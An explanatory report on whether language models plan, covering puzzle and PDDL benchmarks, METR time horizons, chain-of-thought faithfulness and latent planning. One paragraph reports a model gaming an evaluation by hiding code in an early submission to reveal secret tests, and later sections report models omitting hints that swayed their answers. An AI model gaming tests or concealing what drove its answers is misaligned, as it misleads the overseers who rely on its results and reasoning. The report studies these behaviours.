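The best-known negative result came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was Blocksworld. Another was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth involved swapping two rows of checkers.

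Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions that had no reasoning mode, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

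Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the tests. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets each token right with probability $p$ produces a flawless answer of $T$ tokens with probability $p^T$. At 99.99% accuracy per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens, enough for about ten disks, is perfect only 37% of the time. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

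Lawsen is right that the impossible puzzles were a plain mistake. The limit on answer length doesn't explain the collapse, because by Lawsen's own estimate it would only matter from 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. A constant error rate per move doesn't fit well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means it succeeded 95% of the time, the same error rate would give it about a 66% success rate on eight disks, which take 255 moves, but the solutions in its chain of thought were almost never right from eight disks up. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short on purpose, and another tester had recorded a model writing that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

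The argument about the Tower of Hanoi has little to do with planning. The puzzle can be solved with a simple procedure, and the difficulty is repeating it hundreds of times without a mistake. The program that Lawsen asked for is a standard programming exercise, and a model could write it from memory.

River Crossing is more informative because the version with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, so neither impossibility nor length explains a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still went wrong after about four moves, although it could make around 100 correct moves in a row in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, the models of early 2025 were much better at following familiar procedures than at finding short plans in unfamiliar situations.

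### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a very different result on a much harder test. The test has 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

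Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a planner and run it. A program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the classical planners LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per task. Earlier studies had often used LAMA, and the other two were winners from the 2023 competition.

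| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors by elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
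| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total (360 tasks)** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA. GPT-5 solved 205. Among older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the improvement, but their test could not separate the effect of that training from other changes between the models.

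Gemini's lead over the planners is narrow. The three planners do well in different domains, and using the best one for each domain would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Still, the claim that language models can't produce working plans for sizable problems is no longer tenable.

### Recall or planning

The models can't have produced these results by retrieving stored answers. The tasks were new, and the models solved some of them with plans of over 200 steps. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for an elevator task, had 1,729 steps. No document in the training data would contain that sequence of steps for that building and those passengers.

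Familiar names explain part of the models' success at planning tasks, but less of it in the strongest model. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 157 to 93. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by less than 6%, to 231, which was three fewer than the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved.

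A model might also recognise an obfuscated domain from its structure and then apply what it remembers about it. In its chains of thought, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It worked out, for example, that a grid where something pushes things around must be Sokoban. If its success depended on recognising the domain, obfuscation should have hurt it most in the four it never identified. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 141 to 134 in the domains it never identified and from 104 to 97 in those it recognised.

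Small differences in these numbers mean little, since each model attempted each task only once and Gemini did better on Transport with the names removed. A model may also recognise a domain without writing that it has, and whether the written reasoning produces the plan at all is a separate question. Still, there is no sign of a large effect from recognition, which would be hard to miss.

A better rival explanation is that models follow recipes. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch, even when part of a stack was already right. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. The easy recipe for Spanner is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate, but planners often struggle because their estimates of the remaining distance to the goal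 are misleading. Beating a planner on such a domain shows only that the model found the right rule.

Sokoban has no comparable recipe. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there, and a push that looks like progress can turn out much later to have made the task impossible. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini solved 14 with the names removed, so it can solve some problems of this kind, but search still has an advantage where early mistakes are permanent.

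The gap in Rovers, 16 against 31, probably has a different cause. These tasks involve up to 29 vehicles, each with its own position, equipment and samples, and a plan fails if the model loses track of any of them. Goebel and Zips saw the same weakness in earlier models. Gemini also failed nine of 45 tasks in Miconic, although visiting each passenger in turn always works there. It probably found that method but made mistakes while writing out plans for hundreds of passengers.

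Following a recipe and planning are also less distinct here than in Torres y Quevedo's chess machine, whose designer supplied the rules it followed. Nobody gave Gemini a recipe for a domain described in random strings. If it didn't recognise Childsnack, it had to find a method by working out what the actions do, which requires representing their consequences. It also wrote far more reasoning on obfuscated tasks than on plain ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, as one would expect if it was working from the domain's rules. A cleaner test would make the usual recipe fail, for example by limiting the Blocksworld table to three stacks, but none of the eight domains includes such a variant.

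### Cost, guarantees and programs that plan

The planners solved many of these tasks in seconds on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, so the comparison shows what the models can do without showing that they are a sensible way to solve these tasks.

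Models also don't guarantee that every plan they return is valid (soundness) or that they will find a plan whenever one exists (completeness). Adding a verifier fixes the first problem by rejecting every invalid plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) recommends pairing o1 with a verifier, and argues that an ordinary model with a verifier may match o1 for much less money. But a verifier can't make the model find a plan that it keeps missing, or show that a task has no solution. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted valid plans of any length, and classical planners remain far better at finding the shortest one.

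Another way to get guarantees is to have the model write a program. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, gave a model the rules of a domain and two small problems, then asked for Python code that picks an action in any state. Their software only lets the code take legal actions, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. With a fixed limit on time and memory, these programs solved more competition problems than standard planners. Like Shannon's lookup table, the program uses only the current state, so any planning happened while the model was writing it. When the model instead wrote code that estimates the distance to the goal, a conventional search algorithm explored future states.

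Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote better programs when meaningless symbols replaced the names, but *GenePlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's programs became much worse without names. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and Corrêa and colleagues' results also suggest that some models depend on names much more than others.

The obvious alternative to asking a model for a plan used to be having it translate the problem into PDDL for a planner. The advantage of translation is also shrinking. *PDDLCoder* (2026), a system that makes such translations, did best on its own tests with nearly every model. But on one set of plain-English problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash did better by planning directly than by using any translation method other than PDDLCoder. The ranking of methods differed for other models.

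### Long tasks outside the puzzle world

In a formal planning problem, the model knows every rule and every effect in advance. Someone fixing a large program has less complete information, because the error message after one repair may reveal a fault that no one suspected. Measurements of long tasks show how far models get when they can't know everything in advance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most widely used measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model:

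$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

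By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

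Cheating complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one run, the model hid code in an early submission that would reveal the secret tests for its final submission. This shouldn't count as solving the task, but it is fairly good evidence of planning, because the early submission was useful only for what it made possible later.

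A week-long horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, so it doesn't show that a model works from a week-long plan. Models usually finish faster and in fewer steps. They also see the result of each action before choosing the next, so a model could make a lot of progress by responding sensibly to whatever has just happened. METR does exclude tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, and it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. But a model can keep track of earlier results without planning far ahead.

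These tasks show that models can reach distant results in settings where nobody has written down the rules, which the formal tests can't show. But the formal tests are better evidence of looking ahead, because the model has to commit to the whole sequence of steps before any step is carried out.

Models perform worse on tasks where no program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the new METR report that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test designs have improved, from clearly below METR's standard a year ago to around the borderline for the newest models.

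Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. Naam criticizes the extrapolation, so his figures don't contradict METR's measurements on its own tasks. They do suggest that long horizons depend heavily on a clearly stated goal and a reliable test of success, which most jobs lack, unlike PDDL problems.

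## Whether a model's written reasoning is its plan

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a plan. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) prints what DeepSeek-R1 wrote about a small Blocksworld problem with misleading names, where the goal is for object c to "crave" object a, meaning to sit on top of it. The model lists the starting conditions, muddles what each action requires, and eventually gives four steps: feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a. These mean taking block d off block c, putting d down, picking up c and stacking it on a. The model then goes through the preconditions and effects of each step. If this text determined the answer, it was explicit planning and anyone can read the plan. The paper presents it as an example of text that people shouldn't mistake for thinking.

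### What the text could be doing

The text might guide the answer, so that the model puts d down because it wrote that d was in the way. It might have no effect on the answer, in which case the model would have given the same four steps whatever it wrote. Or it might help for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning, since a network does a fixed amount of processing for each token and writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers.

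Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by interfering with the text and seeing what happens to the answer:

| If the text... | Delete the text | Replace it with irrelevant text | Change one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| guides the answer | Answers get worse | Answers get worse | The answer changes to match |
| merely accompanies the answer | No change | No change | No change |
| helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning | Answers get worse | Little change | No matching change |

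Actual results are less clear-cut than the table. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model can often recover after researchers interfere with an important step, because other steps repeat the same information. A model that notices and corrects a planted error also reaches its original answer, even though it has clearly used the text.

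Extra computation helps a little by itself. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numbers and add them without writing any steps. DeepSeek V3 went from 21.1% to 24.1% correct when 50 dots were placed between the question and the answer, and Kimi K2 went from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the network had no question to process yet. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which tested Qwen3-235B, found that filler could not match a real chain of thought.

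Written reasoning could also store useful information in a form that readers misunderstand. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes it as a record that carries a computation from one token to the next, and warns against assuming that the record has its ordinary English meaning. For instance, a model might use "hmm" to mark that it has ruled out two options.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether meaning matters by training small networks to solve mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The written reasoning came from A*, a standard algorithm that searches much as a typical planner does. From its list of cells to explore, it always takes the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

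$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each time it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and these two numbers. The printout is called a trace, and a program can check every line of it, which nobody can do with DeepSeek-R1's English.

The networks had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they started with no training at all. Each learned from 500,000 mazes. One network saw only the mazes and their solutions, and another also saw the correct traces. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a search of some other maze, followed by the right solution. They later fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Qwen3-8B, in the same three ways on 50,000 mazes, with the traces written out in English.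 This table gives the percentage of new mazes that each one solved:

| Training text | Small network, familiar mazes | Small network, long corridors | Small network, open caves | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
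| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given. Its searches described a different maze and sometimes went through walls, but it then usually gave a correct path through the real one. Even networks trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. In one network, trained on shorter searches, nearly half of the correct solutions to the hardest test mazes followed an invalid search.

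Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the small networks further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The swapped-trace network rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on familiar mazes but still produced no valid traces. Another network, trained on correct traces of a different kind of maze, improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. RL on outcomes can therefore improve a model's plans while making its written account of the search less accurate.

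A swapped trace contains nothing about the maze the network is solving, so the network must have found the path in its internal activity. The traces may have helped by giving it more computation, or writing them in training may have taught it how grids work. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the networks differed in their training as well as in what they wrote during the test. It also doesn't show that the network with correct traces ignored them. Testing that would require editing one of its traces and seeing whether the path changed.

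The results for Qwen3-8B were quite different. Training with swapped traces gave it no real advantage over training on solutions alone, while correct traces added 21 percentage points on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the model trained with swapped traces did far better than the base model, which solved about 1% of familiar mazes. Training on solutions alone is the fairer comparison, since the researchers had not trained the base model on mazes.

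Pretraining plausibly explains the difference. A network trained from scratch on mazes can learn what a line of a trace means only from that training, and shuffling the traces ensured that the lines meant nothing useful. A pretrained model was trained on a vast amount of text in which a sentence like "the bridge is closed" affects what people do next. When it writes such a sentence itself, the probabilities of the steps that follow will probably change too. A small maze network is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a frontier model.

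The maze experiments show that learning to write reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the meaning of that reasoning isn't what improves them. They also weaken one piece of evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro works from the rules of a planning task, which is that it wrote far more reasoning when the tasks were obfuscated. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave a maze network 100 grids with open space between start and goal, it solved five and often wrote extremely long traces, so long reasoning may just be a sign that a problem is unfamiliar.

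### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include most of the maze team, want researchers to stop describing this text as reasoning or thinking. As further evidence, they fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and the models did better after training on incorrect intermediate steps than on correct ones. Seeing a model's reasoning also made study participants trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were right. Kambhampati's group recommends checking the solution and ignoring how convincing the reasoning sounds.

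They also object to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1, when the model wrote "aha" and changed its approach. They argue that a person's "aha" can express a sudden change of mind, but that the model has no such internal state, and the only difference at its next step is one more token in its input. This doesn't settle the question, because one token can change everything a model writes next, much as adding "not" to an instruction changes what a person does. Researchers would need to test whether "aha" has such an effect.

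Their position is more moderate than their title. They accept that the text can have a readable meaning, but think this may be a coincidence inherited from human writing. They also exempt tool calls, such as search queries and database commands, because programs outside the model have to be able to process them. Much of what an agent plans to do ends up as tool calls, so their objection applies to the deliberation before an action and not to the action itself.

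*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, argues that imitating the steps of human reasoning is itself a way of reasoning, since it can produce new information. This is a good answer to those who dismiss the text merely because it is imitation, but it assumes that the steps help produce the result, which Kambhampati and colleagues doubt. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) agrees with them that most reasoning happens outside the written text, but accepts that written steps can be part of the reasoning when a task requires them.

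### Editing the reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues ask for more than circumstantial evidence that a model's written reasoning corresponds to what the network computes. Experiments that edit this reasoning provide some stronger evidence. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning (for example, from a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue.

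Gemma-2-9B's answers depended more on its written steps when the problems were harder for it. On grade-school mathematics, where it normally gets 86.5% of the problems right, it followed an error in those steps to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On difficult multistep arithmetic, it did so in 64.5% of cases.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises the possibility that models in such experiments copy whatever answer the text states. Some of Jia and Mu's edits did state a wrong answer, but changing a number partway through a calculation usually doesn't, so copying is an unlikely explanation for the 64.5%. Jia and Mu's labels were less reliable on a broader set of hard reasoning problems. The labels indicated that the model had followed the error in 44% of cases, but two people who checked a sample found that it had done so in 24%, which was still more than on the easier sets.

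A small model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs was much harder to mislead than Gemma. It followed the error in 16.8% of cases on the hard reasoning set, compared with Gemma's 40.9%, and seemed to correct itself more often. A model can fix an error in its written reasoning and still use that reasoning, so these results don't show that the reasoning has no effect on its answers.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the network's internal activity instead of its text. Their problems listed facts about invented names, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each result. The researchers recorded the activity at one written result in an altered version of the problem, then inserted it at the same step in the original. If the model relied on that step, its answer should switch to a name they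 had worked out beforehand. In Qwen3-4B, the answer switched to that name 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activity at a random place.

Editing the text itself switched the answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane regard this as an overestimate, because the model may just be rereading the altered text. But a model that rereads its written plan and answers accordingly is still guided by that plan. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains grew longer, with the rate falling from 68.4% at two facts to 29.7% at six, so harder problems don't always make written steps more important.

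Evidence also comes from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probes did this far better than chance before the model had started its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy rose much more gradually, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer as it wrote.

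None of these experiments involves editing a plan. Arithmetic and chains of facts mostly have one correct next step, whereas planning involves choosing between actions. A more direct test would be to insert a false statement, such as "the second van has no fuel", into a model's reasoning about a delivery task and check whether the final plan avoids that van. Outsiders can't easily do this with the strongest models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning.

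### What models leave out

Another kind of experiment tests whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately reports what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

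Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 now scored 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging more lenient. The models least often acknowledged hints claiming that they had given the same answer before (35.5%), and most often acknowledged answers described as coming from unauthorised access (79.4%). A rougher keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A model's final answer is therefore a much worse guide than its chain of thought to whether it used a hint.

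These hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a version of the experiment with harder hints. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B on mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. One hint gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. Among 21,272 runs with hints that the models couldn't use without written steps, METR found only three in which a model might have both left out the main steps and failed to mention the hint.

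METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made the models more open about using them. The models still didn't reliably admit to using a clue, including the complex ones, but they did show the reasoning that the clue required.

### False reasons and real plans

A hypothetical example from METR shows how these two results are compatible. A model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2. It gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The story about the dream is false, but the calculation does lead to the answer. Similarly, a manager might choose a supplier because his cousin owns it, tell his colleagues that it was the cheapest, and then work out a careful delivery schedule. The schedule is still a plan, even though he lied about why he chose the supplier.

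A model's written reasoning can be accurate without showing that the model planned. For example, a model could truthfully write that it recognised a puzzle and remembered the solution. Experiments that put a hint in the prompt test whether a model reports the hint's influence on its answer. They don't test whether it plans, which means choosing actions because of the outcomes it predicts.

Models sometimes argue for answers that they reached on other grounds. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue in one conversation that X is bigger than Y and in another that Y is bigger than X. A plausible case for either answer to a yes-or-no question is easy to write, but plausible writing can't turn 200 arbitrary moves into a valid plan for an unfamiliar task. To produce such a plan, a model has to keep track of what each move does, either in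 the text or in the network's internal activity.

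## Whether models look ahead without writing a plan

Tracing a 200-move plan inside a network is still too difficult, so researchers who study latent (unwritten) planning mostly look at much smaller cases, in which a model picks one word because of another it will write later. Several of these studies include base models, so they give fairly direct evidence on whether learning to predict text can produce planning without RL.

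### Why predicting text might reward looking ahead

Next-token training may sound too short-sighted to teach a model anything about later words. But people often choose a word because of what they are about to say, so predicting that word well means anticipating what follows it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the example "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is "a" or "an", depending on the noun after it. The right probability for "an" is a sum over everything that could come next:

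$$P(\text{an} \mid s) = \sum_{w} P(\text{an } w \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the sentence so far and $w$ is any word that can follow "an". If 60% of writers would continue with "an accountant", 10% with "an auditor" and 30% with "a bookkeeper", the right probability for "an" is 0.7. A model that works out the likely noun can get this probability right even for a description it has never seen. But a model could also do fairly well without looking ahead, by learning that "an" is common after any mention of financial records.

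Training could also teach a network to compute some things before they are needed. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the computation at each token can draw on the network's activity at every earlier token. So when a model predicts the tenth token badly, backpropagation also changes how it processes the third. The model could learn to compute something at the third token that is useless for predicting the fourth but helps with the tenth. Wu, Morris and Levine call this pre-caching in their 2024 paper *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Their alternative, breadcrumbs, is that information useful for the next token also happens to help with later ones. In a story about a trial, for instance, representing the courtroom helps predict both the next word and words a paragraph later.

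Wu and his colleagues separated breadcrumbs from pre-caching by training some models "myopically". They blocked the part of the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier computation, so these models could leave breadcrumbs but had no incentive to pre-cache. On an artificial task that rewards early computation, ordinary training did much better than myopic training. On ordinary text the difference was small, which suggests that most of the apparent lookahead was a by-product of predicting the next word, although pre-caching increased with model size.

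Even pre-caching is not enough to count as planning, because a model could compute something early and store it until needed without the result affecting any words in between.

### Why it might fail to

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task that next-token training fails to teach. Several paths lead out from the centre of a star-shaped graph, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network is given the centre, the goal and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and has to write out the nodes from the centre to the goal. The only real choice is which path to take at the start.

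Suppose the correct answer is 4, 17, 8, 23. In training, the network predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its input, a method called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 8, 17 is already in its input, and only one connection leads onward from 17. It can therefore find 8, and then 23 in the same way, without knowing where the path ends. Once the network has learned this shortcut, only the first step out of the centre, from 4 to 17, is left to learn. Getting that step right requires tracing a whole path, and training doesn't reward tracing part of one. The network ends up guessing the first step. With five paths, it chooses correctly about a fifth of the time, and otherwise follows a wrong path to its end without error.

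The task is easy. Networks learned it when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, because each step is then a lookup. Some also learned it in the normal direction when they had to predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier nodes. The difficulty comes from showing the network those nodes during training, which removes the need to work out where a step leads.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing has a milder effect of the same kind on ordinary language. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalized for that one mistake, but the training text then supplies "an", so the model continues from the correct word. They suggest that RL on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Their experiments don't test this.

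### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans latently for a later word if an internal representation causes it both to write that word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. Because their definition requires backward planning, it is close to the one used in this report.

Their example of forward planning alone is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which a model can predict without knowing the capital. Unless the representation of Austin helps to produce "is", the model has not chosen any word to lead up to "Austin".

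If a probe can read "Austin" from the network's activity at "Texas", that is even weaker evidence of planning. Probes can pick up information that a network never uses. They can also succeed when there is nothing to plan. For example, if a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later outputs are easy to predict at any point.

Hanna and Ameisen show the problem with an experiment in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Before the models started writing, probes could predict which of four common animals the models would choose, with an accuracy score (F1) of about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for the best models. The researchers then replaced all the activity at the prompt's last token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal, and most kept the original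 one. Copies of the information elsewhere in the prompt might explain this. But the models' sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence for both conditions comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

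The researchers had trained a second network to break Claude's internal activity into features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept. At the line break before the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also insert a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and Claude would write a line ending with it.

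Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words before it, from "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads naturally to a habit. If Claude had selected the rhyme only at the end of the line, the earlier words should have stayed the same. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the examples persuasive but point out that there are few of them and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed model.

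A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gives another example from a newer Claude model. After a line about a soldier marching into the night, the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". As with the carrot couplet, changing the planned rhyme also changed the wording before it. Both Claude models had been through post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining), so neither example shows which stage of training produced the ability.

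### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of mechanism in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). Their main test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". The two smallest models always predicted "a". The 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and the 14B model gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

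The researchers then traced which features led to the choice of article. In the accountant example, the 14B model had active features for "accountant" at the word "is", two words before writing the noun. These activated other features that promote "an". To test whether the noun features mattered, the researchers switched them off in cases a model had got right, and the correct article became less likely. They also boosted the features to five times their normal strength in cases a model had got wrong, which made the correct article much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

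Both interventions had an effect almost only when the answer was "an", as expected if "a" is the default, which a model can produce without information about the noun. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they had much of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably. When they failed, far fewer features for the coming noun were active.

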